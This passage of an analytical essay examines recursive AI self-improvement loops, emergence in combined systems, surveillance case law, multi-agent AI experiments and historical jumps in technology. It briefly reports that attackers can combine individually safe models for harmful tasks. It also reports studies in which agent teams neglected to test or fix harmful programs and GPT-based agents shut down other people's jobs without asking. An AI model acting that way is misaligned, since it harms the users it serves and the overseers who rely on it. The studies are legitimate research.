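| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. In practice, r would fall as researchers approached the limits of what a chip can do, so the growth that occurs when r is above 1 would also end.

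Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a middle value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In the table, that range covers outcomes from centuries of slowing progress to a burst lasting well under two years. Historical data on software progress cannot narrow the range much, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew at the same time, making it hard to tell how much each contributed.

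### Signs of the loop in 2026

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% or less in February and March. The Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by KSL, adds that Claude took part in more than 90% of the research and that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. No part of the work was fully autonomous. The estimate is based on ratings by Claude models, using an outside research group's scale.

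The share of research that AI leads does not measure loop gain, because AI could lead a quarter of the research without making it faster if people spent the time they saved checking the results. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises better evidence, on speed, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

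The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. Outsiders can therefore check the headline number better than the reasons for it. According to Globaia's summary of the report, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers.

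Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from the doubled pace how much AI must be helping. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, so software progress must speed up more than twofold, perhaps two to three times. Software discoveries require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, so Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic staff informally report.

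A writer at Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that speeding up labour about fivefold would double overall progress, and rejects an earlier Anthropic claim that implied a speed-up of about fortyfold would be needed. The disagreement is about how much chips limit research, which affects how high r must be for progress to speed itself up. In Cotra's simple model, r must exceed 2 rather than 1 if AI adds labour while the chips for experiments stay fixed. Better software eases this limit somewhat, because each experiment then needs less computing.

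Cotra concludes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, may be less than a year away. The article also quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's figures in which research is close to fully automated by the end of 2027. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* is more cautious, describing full self-improvement as possible sooner than most institutions are ready for, but "not inevitable".

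The doubled pace is weaker support for these dates than it seems, because a loop with a gain of only 0.5 also doubles progress. If ordinary research supplies one unit of improvement a year, and each unit leads to another half a unit through AI's help, the total settles at two units a year. Cotra's own point that ideas are getting harder to find also weakens the case for extrapolating, since AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. A new technique can also double the pace once without any loop closing. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew about 90% faster from April 2024, which it linked to the rise of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

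The 2026 figures are still hard to dismiss. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with one step up and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models METR saw are not. So a software loop with some gain almost certainly exists, though it is unclear whether the gain is above 1. This loop is an awkward example for people who expect a transition from combining technologies, because it runs almost entirely inside data centres and needs hardly any sensors. Industrial loops would need sensing, machines and AI together, but there is no comparable measurement for them.

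### What smooths the change

Real networks are uneven, which blurs the threshold. Suppose a tenth of the devices have five links each on average and the rest have 0.2, so the overall average is 0.68. A random network with the same average spread evenly would have no giant cluster. In the uneven network, almost all of the well-connected devices and some of the others form a cluster that holds about 22% of the network. Doubling every device's links raises the average to 1.36. The even network then has a giant cluster holding 48% of its devices, while the uneven network's cluster holds only 35%. The uneven network's cluster starts earlier and grows more slowly, so nothing dramatic happens when the average passes 1.

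Abrupt changes also look gradual in aggregate when companies cross their thresholds at different times. If a thousand companies each reorganise around AI within a single month, but those months fall at random across ten years, there would be about eight reorganisations a month. National statistics would show a smooth change even though each company changed abruptly. An avalanche needs thresholds that lie close together, as in Puelma Touzel's case of equally strong conventions. If everyone buys a technology from the same few platforms, their thresholds could line up, since one update reaches every customer on the same day.

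Physical steps slow a loop without necessarily lowering its gain. Forethought expects the software loop to have the shortest delays, because each pass requires training a new model, and the chip-production loop the longest, because each pass requires building new factories. A loop with a gain of 1.5 per pass grows about 650-fold in four years if each pass takes three months, but only 1.5-fold if each pass takes four years. Physical steps can also limit the whole loop. The Decoder reports that even in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, computing power limits the pace, so chip factories would eventually hold back the software loop.

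Even a clean measurement may not show whether a loop's gain is above or below 1. The table gives the total effect of an initial change of 1.

| Passes round the loop | Gain 0.99 | Gain 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 11.6 |
| 50 | 40 | 66 |
| 200 | 87 | 639 |

If a new generation of models arrives every three months, ten passes take two and a half years. By then the two loops would differ by about a tenth, far less than the spread of METR's estimate, even though one will level off at 100 and the other has no limit. Gains far from 1 are much easier to tell apart. After ten passes, a loop with a gain of 0.5 reaches 2 and one with a gain of 1.5 reaches 171. If METR repeats its assessment in late 2027 and finds Anthropic still moving at about twice the old pace, a gain well above 1 would be very hard to defend.

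## What studying the parts one by one can miss

In Puelma Touzel's model, tests of individual agents miss a change that comes from how the platform pairs them. The fifth premise, that nobody could foresee the outcome from the parts alone, generalises from cases like this. Physicists, engineers and sociologists have argued for versions of this premise since the 1970s, using examples that are more precise than the slogans based on them.

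### Sound parts, wrong forecasts

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the world from them. His first example was ammonia, a pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. Under quantum mechanics, the nitrogen passes through the base and back about 30 billion times a second, so the molecule never stays lopsided. A student who confirmed the theory on ammonia might expect other pyramidal molecules to flip too. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of the rate. Nobody had measured any flipping in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms made by a living thing keeps its handedness permanently. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but a prediction that ignored their size would fail.

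Anderson's strongest example is superconductivity, in which a material carries current without resistance. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed 30 years before anyone explained it. But Anderson doubted whether physics offered a useful parallel for cultural and biological systems, a caution that people who borrow the title "More Is Different" tend to leave out. His examples also involve vast numbers of particles that nobody arranged, whereas engineers choose the wiring of a sensor network and can run a small one before they build a large one.

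In *Thinking in Systems* (2008), the environmental scientist Donella Meadows models a system closer to these, a car dealer who orders more cars when sales rise. Deliveries take several days, so the dealer orders too many, then cuts back too far, and the stock swings up and down. Reacting faster makes the swings worse, and reacting more slowly calms them.

Connected exit signs could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the queue at a building's east exit suddenly has 60 more people than the queue at the west exit, and the signs redirect people every minute to even them out. The counts are exact but a minute old. If Dₜ is the difference at minute t, and the signs correct a share k of the last difference they have on record, then

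Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ − k·Dₜ₋₁

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs correct all of it (k = 1) | 60 | 60 | 0 | −60 | −60 | 0 | 60 |
| Signs correct a quarter (k = 0.25) | 60 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 19 | 11 | 7 |

Someone who tested the counters and the signs separately would find that both work. But if the signs corrected the whole difference, the crowd would still surge from one exit to the other and back every six minutes. A one-line equation predicts this, so someone who studied the parts together with their connections and delays would have caught the problem on paper. Meadows therefore corrects a careless kind of analysis but does not show that the outcome was unforeseeable.

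*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, starts with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A fault in a water-cleaning system stopped the main pumps that fed the steam generators. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves on their lines closed after maintenance. A relief valve opened as designed and then stuck open, but a control-room light indicated that it had closed, because the light tracked the command to the valve and not its position. This misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling. An inspector examining each fault beforehand could have found it minor, with a backup behind it.

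Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable where parts interact in unplanned ways and one event follows another too fast for anyone to intervene. A plant with 1,000 components has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million trios, far too many to test, which supports his argument. His theory is weaker on measurement, because he sorted industries by judgement. Researchers who later studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control also found people running complicated, fast-moving operations for years with very few accidents.

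Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that accidents can happen even when no part fails. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a brief, normal signal from sensors in the legs as the legs unfolded. The software treated the signal as touchdown, as specified, and shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. The legs, sensors and software would each have passed inspection. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, so engineers should write down what the system must never do and then check what enforces those limits.

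Her method suits the predictive fire system. For example, sprinklers might cool a temperature sensor, and a forecasting model trained on fires without sprinklers might then wrongly classify the corridor as clear, even though every device was working to specification.

### Why study by parts usually works

Herbert Simon agreed that wholes are hard to infer from parts, but expected studying the parts separately to work most of the time. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within their own groups and only weakly between groups.

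Herbert Simon imagined a building with perfect insulation outside, good walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles within them. If temperature differences between neighbouring cubicles halve every 20 minutes and those between rooms halve every 35 hours, then after two hours the cubicle differences have shrunk to a sixty-fourth of their original size, while the room differences have shrunk by only about 4%. Over those two hours, an engineer can study one room and ignore the others. Over several days the rooms affect one another, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer in each room is enough to follow the changes.

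Simon also argued that we should expect such systems because complex things made of stable units are the ones that have had time to form. In his example, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts. One has to start again whenever the phone interrupts him, while the other makes stable units of ten parts and then joins the units in tens. With a 1 in 100 chance of interruption as each part is added, Simon estimated that the first man needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives closer to 2,000, which still supports his argument.

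The fifth premise therefore depends on how strong the links are. Suppose a curtain replaces the wall between two rooms, so that their differences halve in 40 minutes instead of 35 hours. After two hours the differences have shrunk to an eighth, and the engineer has no useful period in which to treat one room alone. Simon may also have trusted his theory too much when applying it to societies. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a post on the philosophy of social science, calls his account of them significantly incomplete because he held to near-decomposability into the 1990s and never took up the later theory of complex adaptive systems.

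Simon himself noted two facts that bear on sensors, platforms and AI. Telephone wires let particular people interact strongly at a distance, so location no longer determines who belongs to which group. And a person can hold only one conversation at a time, which limits the number of strong links anyone can have. Software doesn't have this limit, because it can exchange messages with thousands of other programs at once.

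A platform's message broker, like the one in the two-floor building, makes the system easier to study part by part, but it also gives every device the same point of failure.

Machine learning can link separate agents in a way that a wiring diagram would not show, because many of them can run the same model. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 GPT agents a choice of roads and a routing tip. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Each agent would have looked like a cautious driver if tested by itself. Two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not converge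 on one road, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) provides an even cleaner case. Groups of nine agents had to spread their requests so that eight jobs got done. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their instructions, and in another each saw a different number. The complete set of instructions was identical in both conditions, and the share of requests going to the main option was nearly identical. But with the model Sol, nine groups finished every job when the numbers differed within the group, and none did when they matched. With Gemini, the counts were 13 and one. The result changes when agents trade places between groups, so it fails Wimsatt's swapping condition, and no one could have predicted it from a list of the agents and their instructions.

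### A life assembled from harmless sightings

American courts have spent 16 years on a problem in which the whole seems to matter more than the parts. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that police who followed a car using a radio beeper had not conducted a search, because a driver on public roads is in plain view. That seems to imply that observing a driver any number of times is not a search either.

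In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court declined to assess a suspect's car trips one by one. Police had used a GPS device to track Antoine Jones's car for 28 days. The judges reasoned that a stranger might see any one of his trips but nobody would see them all, and that a month of trips reveals what no single trip does. A visit to a gynaecologist, for example, reveals much more about a woman if she goes to a baby-supply shop some weeks later. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that even four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of people in the phone records of 1.5 million.

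The Supreme Court heard the same case as *United States v. Jones* (2012) and decided it on the narrower ground that police had physically attached a device to the car. Five justices, in separate opinions, also thought that long-term tracking itself invaded privacy. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that before computers, following someone for weeks was so difficult and expensive that the police rarely did it.

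In 2014, Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that covert pursuit with five cars cost about $275 an hour, while GPS tracking cost $10 an hour over one day and 36 cents an hour over 28 days. They suggested that a technique at least ten times cheaper than the old one should count as a breach of privacy. By these figures, GPS tracking costs about $240 in total however long the device stays on the car, while 28 days of pursuit costs nearly $185,000. This change passes the dynamics test because the old rule, that cost grows with every hour of watching, would not fit GPS tracking at any hourly rate.

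In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of records showing which masts a phone has connected to. It left open whether a shorter period would count. The law professor Orin Kerr had raised this problem in 2012 when he criticised the mosaic theory, which judges the steps of an investigation together. He asked how long tracking must last before it becomes a search, which methods count towards the total, and whether observations by two police forces should be combined. He thought courts should keep judging each step separately.

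In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court majority declined to set a threshold for how much location data police can obtain before it counts as a search. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had no suspect, so they got a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the scene around the time of the crime. Google logged the location of users who had turned on a service called Location History about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. It gave police anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, then the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to amount to a search. Justice Elena Kagan replied that the protection does not depend on the quantity of information. She added that a grace period of six hours, for example, would leave judges guessing whether the clock restarts after a half-hour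 break. Her concern was that the police could have a complete record of everyone's movements and choose afterwards which hours to read. Justice Alito, dissenting, argued that Chatrie had given his location to Google voluntarily, much as a customer gives financial details to a bank.

The ruling both supports and weakens the systems argument. Officers need a suspect before they can tail one, whereas the Location History database let them start with a place and a time and work back to a person. That is a new ability, so it passes the function test. But Kagan also relied on the point that a single trip, to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, can be private. If so, some of the harm that people attribute to combining sightings comes from individual sightings.

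The outcome did not surprise lawyers. The defendant in *Knotts* warned in 1983 that the police would be able to watch any citizen at any time, and the Court answered that different principles might apply if that became possible. The legal rule failed because it assessed sightings one at a time, which is a narrower fault than being unable to foresee the system.

Weakening one link in a combined system can undo the change that the combination produced. In 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. The wider system is harder to take apart. According to Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, the decision gives lower courts no guidance on whether the government may buy comparable data from brokers, and it leaves open whether the warrant in the case was valid.

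### General ability from limited agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by five Google DeepMind researchers, applies the fifth premise to AI itself. Most safety work assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, will arrive as one model that its developer can test before release. The paper's patchwork hypothesis is that general ability might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

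In one example, an agent has to produce a financial report. It asks a second agent to search for company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write and run code that analyses the trends, then it combines the results. Such networks would grow because a top model is needlessly expensive for most tasks and specialised agents can charge less. Shared protocols would let agents from different makers find and instruct one another. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will have few connections and the risk will be lower.

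Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching the difficulty of the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether the traffic between agents forms stable, heavily used clusters, which they call intelligence cores. They concede that skills might accumulate slowly without crossing a threshold, in which case observers would have to follow trends. A better program for assigning tasks might instead bring a sudden jump.

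Some evidence supports the concern about testing. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in 2025 that an attacker can combine individually safe models to carry out harmful tasks that neither does reliably alone. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen report that OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from a large number of agents working together.

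The evidence for a patchwork of *limited* agents is much weaker. The four agents in the financial example differ mainly in their tools, and a single capable agent can hold all four. Tomašev and colleagues also cite the short tasks that agents could manage, under three hours of software work for most models, but single agents have since gone well past that. Every such gain leaves less for a network to add. Kim and colleagues' comparison of teams with single agents also suggests that networks add less as single agents improve. The definition is a problem too. A network may include people, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that this could trivialise the idea, since a company with AI tools can already do most things. They answer that such a network still counts, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hire people only for narrow jobs. That rule is reasonable but would be hard to apply,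 because in a mixed network it may be unclear who set the goal.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

Two groups of researchers tested in autumn 2026 whether good behaviour by single agents carries over to teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The 100 test patients included 28 cases, and catching 27 of them while treating nobody else would cost an average of $1,445, so the agents could not meet both targets.

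Teams of agents tended to write programs that missed more patients than a single agent's did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less with the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. Testing a single agent therefore didn't predict how a team would do, nor did testing a team on one task predict how it would do on another.

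Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency for people to act less readily in an emergency when others are present, which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described in 1968. Agents in teams less often ran the finished program on real data, less often noticed the harm, and less often tried to fix it when they did. If these behaviours caused the gap, teams and single agents that tested, noticed and fixed equally often should score about the same. On the sepsis task, adjusting for the three behaviours cut the average gap from 24 points to 4. On the news task, they consistently accounted for the gap with only one model. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours with access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, though it had to quote evidence.

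Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Giving one coder authority over the whole program's safety, along with a written safety specification, brought the sepsis teams back to roughly the single agent's level.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different person. In one setting, four to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent handling everyone's requests achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Agents running on GPT models often shut down or shrank other people's jobs without asking.

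In a fully booked clinic, where agents could already read shared patient notes, teams without a messaging tool did as well as or better than teams with one for four of the five models. Specific instructions helped far more. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, use what they heard from other callers and finish the booking during the call. A single agent without those instructions succeeded 84.3% of the time.

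The comparison favors the single agent because it sees every user's request at once, which few real users would allow. Even so, Paliskara and colleagues chose tasks that were each within one agent's ability, so the shortfall comes from how the agents worked together. Both studies are good evidence against certifying agents one at a time, but weaker evidence that nobody could have predicted the results. Psychologists had half a century of experiments on bystanders to draw on, and a manager who has seen each member of a team assume that someone else had checked the work might have guessed the result.

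### What a systems claim has to predict

The claim that a combined system will behave in surprising ways is true of almost any system if a surprise of any size at any date counts, so it is useless as a forecast. A system-level analysis is credible only if it makes a prediction that an analysis of the parts does not, and makes it before anyone switches on the combined system. It should name the link responsible for the predicted effect, so that somebody can cut the link and see whether the effect goes away. It should also identify systems that will behave just as their parts suggest. Otherwise, a theorist who expects trouble everywhere is credited with predicting each accident but not faulted for the systems that run without trouble.

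Some of the claims above meet this standard better than others. The equation for the exit signs gives the period of the surge and the setting that stops it. Srinivasan and colleagues predicted that a gap would shrink if their explanation was right. It shrank on one task and mostly did not on the other, which shows that the prediction could fail. Perrow's theory meets the standard less well, because there is no agreed way to score a plant's complexity before it has an accident. Testing the patchwork hypothesis requires a list of tasks fixed in advance and a comparison of the network's score with that of the best single agent given the same tools and budget.

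Testable predictions can also be made about joined sensors, platforms and AI. Suppose every building on a street buys its evacuation signs from one supplier, and all the signs run the same model on the same live data. A systems analyst who has read Ezaki and colleagues should predict that drills in one building at a time will go well, but that a drill in all of them at once will send everyone to the same corner. The analyst should also expect people to spread out if each building gets a slightly different instruction. If the joint drill goes as smoothly as the single ones, the prediction of crowding was wrong for that street.

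## How often technology has jumped in the past

Earlier technologies can also help us judge whether combining sensors, platforms and AI will produce a qualitative transition. Inventors have combined separate technologies for centuries, and researchers have tried to measure how often progress then jumped ahead of its trend.

### Almost every invention is a combination

W. Brian Arthur argues in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that inventors build new technologies from older ones, a theory the World Economic Forum drew on for its 3C framework. *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, also by Arthur, gives the example of the triode, a vacuum tube that Lee de Forest developed in the early 1900s to improve the detection of radio signals. In 1911 and 1912 engineers combined it with standard circuit parts to make a working amplifier. Similar parts, connected differently, gave an oscillator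 that produced radio waves of a single frequency, which made broadcasting possible. Engineers also used triodes as switches, which they wired together into the logic circuits of early computers.

Penicillin looks like an exception to Arthur's view that new technologies are combinations of existing ones, because Alexander Fleming found it in a mould. Arthur replies that turning it into a medicine took existing processes for isolating, purifying and delivering the active substance. That is true, but it stretches "combination" to cover every technology, since people need existing tools to make anything.

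*An Experiment in Evolution* describes a computer experiment that Arthur ran with Wolfgang Polak in 2005. Their program began with one simple logic circuit, wired copies together at random, and kept any result that met a need on a fixed list. Each kept circuit became a part for later attempts. After about 250,000 steps, several runs had produced a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers, although more than 10^177,554 circuits have the same number of inputs and outputs and only one of them adds correctly. When Arthur and Polak removed the intermediate needs from the list, the program did not meet the complex ones. Progress also came in bursts: a full adder, which adds single digits and a carry, might appear after 32,000 steps, and versions for longer numbers soon followed. The rule for making circuits never changed, so a burst after a long quiet period is weak evidence that a system's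 dynamics have changed.

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) measures how often inventions combine technologies, using the codes that the US Patent Office assigns to describe what is new in an invention. Of the patents granted between 1790 and 2010, 77% had at least two codes. The share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12% at the end of the period. About 60% of new patents had a set of codes that no earlier patent had, and this share held steady for almost 200 years, even though the creation of new codes slowed sharply after about 1870. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, cites another patent study in which the share with new combinations rose from 50% to more than 75%. The share evidently depends on the method, but it is high in both studies.

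If combination is the normal case, it is no sign of a transition. Nearly nine in ten recent patents are combinations, including many small improvements. Breadth is not a reliable sign either. The patent on recombinant DNA, the technique behind genetic engineering, carries 24 codes, but 20 of them belong to the same broad class. A proponent who lists the technologies that will converge still has to show that the result passes the function test or the dynamics test.

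### More ideas than anyone can try

A hundred ideas make 4,950 possible pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. In the simplest model in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014), every pair is equally likely to yield something new. Doubling the number of inventions therefore quadruples the pace of invention, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 40 years, the next takes 20 and the one after that 10, so the total in the model becomes infinite after 80 years. Such growth can look unremarkable for a long time. In a worked example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, the number of ideas seems to grow exponentially for five rounds and then explodes in the sixth.

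Solé and colleagues fitted such a curve to US patents since 1980 and found that it reached infinity in 2027. But the number of ordinary patents granted has not surged, staying between about 315,000 and 355,000 a year from 2019 to 2024.

In their fuller model, which includes ageing, the number of inventions can still grow explosively if old ones keep some usefulness for ever. But if each invention combines with only a limited number of its successors, the pool of usable parts stops growing and invention settles at a constant pace. The patent study that Jones cites found that more than 80% of all technologies ever developed still turn up in new patents, so ageing alone probably isn't holding invention back.

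Weitzman (1998) argued in *Recombinant Growth* that growth is limited by people's ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas and tests 100 pairs of them a year, and one pair in ten yields a new idea. After a year it has 110 ideas, and the ten new ones have created 1,045 new pairs, about ten times as many as the laboratory tested. After ten years it has 200 ideas and has tried 1,000 of 19,900 pairs. It still gains ten ideas a year, however many pairs remain untried, because it can test only 100 a year.

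*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) explores how deep learning could help researchers choose better pairs of ideas to combine. As Jones notes, its growth model assumes that the yield from extra combinations eventually falls to zero, to prevent explosive growth. The model therefore can't settle whether growth would explode.

Trying every possible recipe would also bring less improvement than one might expect from the number of recipes. Ten ingredients, each either included or left out, make 1,024 recipes, and 20 make about a million. The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream. Jones shows that if excellent recipes are rare enough, the best of a million is only about twice as good as the best of a thousand. Steady growth in ingredients then produces steady growth in quality. The result depends on how rare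 excellent recipes are, which nobody can observe directly. If they are more common than Jones assumes, growth speeds up.

### Counting the jumps

The most detailed count of past jumps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of AI, which continued the work until 2020. The group extends the earlier trend on some measure and calculates how many years it would have taken to reach the new level. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stands at 600, has been rising by two units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. At the earlier rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

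The researchers collected about 90 suggestions, some by offering a bounty, and investigated those with usable data, which gave them 38 trends in 21 areas. They reported jumps of more than ten years' progress, called those of at least 100 years large, and called a jump robust if they judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend. They found a jump of more than ten years in 20 of the trends and a large one in 15. Ten events account for the jumps that were both large and robust.

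| Event | Measure | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
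| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, and such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the group looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. It describes its results as a loose upper bound.

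Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains how two smooth trends can produce a jump. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually after 1903, but they could not compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the record for crossing speed all at once.

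Missiles made the same kind of jump. An unpowered projectile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first missile to cross it was bound to be much faster than any aircraft. Grace points out that anyone watching rocket speeds could plausibly have forecast this. Both cases are evidence against the fifth premise, since the thresholds were visible in the separate trends beforehand.

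A jump may matter more as a sign of a new rate of progress than as a single event. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the 1987 ceramic superconductor and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace made this comparison quickly and recommends checking it before relying on it.

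### Features and performance

The most useful result in the data is that AI Impacts found large jumps in 11 of 16 trends in product features but in none of six trends in product performance. A product feature, such as the size of a ship, is desirable without being the whole purpose of the product. A performance measure, such as the cotton that one person can clean in a day, comes close to that purpose. If the 11 trends with jumps had been a random selection from the 22, they would have included no performance trends only about once in 160 tries. That figure overstates the evidence because some trends overlap, including four that measure the height of tall structures in slightly different ways.

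The histories suggest that single features jump because someone determined to improve one can sacrifice others. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could shell a city from 75 miles away, but it carried a small payload, wore out its barrel quickly and could hit nothing smaller than a city. The first Atlantic cable took over 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered any message longer than about 1,400 words sooner. Overall performance depends on many features together, so sacrificing one to improve another gains little.

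For the same reason, a record number of connected sensors or a record AI model size deserves less weight than a record for lives saved per fire. But six trends are too few to rule out leaps in performance. AI Impacts classed nuclear weapons by a physical property, yet they were also a major change in what an explosive can do.

Several areas close to this subject had no jump of more than ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found none in data rate multiplied by distance between 1840 and 2015, from the telegraph to optical fibre. This finding depends on the choice of curve. Optical fibre was a 27-year jump on an ordinary exponential trend, but AI Impacts judged that an accelerating curve fitted better. A warning added to the page in 2023 mentions uncorrected errors that probably do not affect the conclusion.

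AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the rating of the best chess program rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 worth four years of progress, which was partly due to new hardware. The public saw the break in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In image recognition, AlexNet cut the error rate in an annual contest from at least 25% to 16.4% in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this was three to six years ahead of trend, but the earlier trend covered only two years, too short a period to establish much. The result also persuaded many researchers to switch to deep neural networks, a change in method that the error rate does not measure.

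### A broader sample

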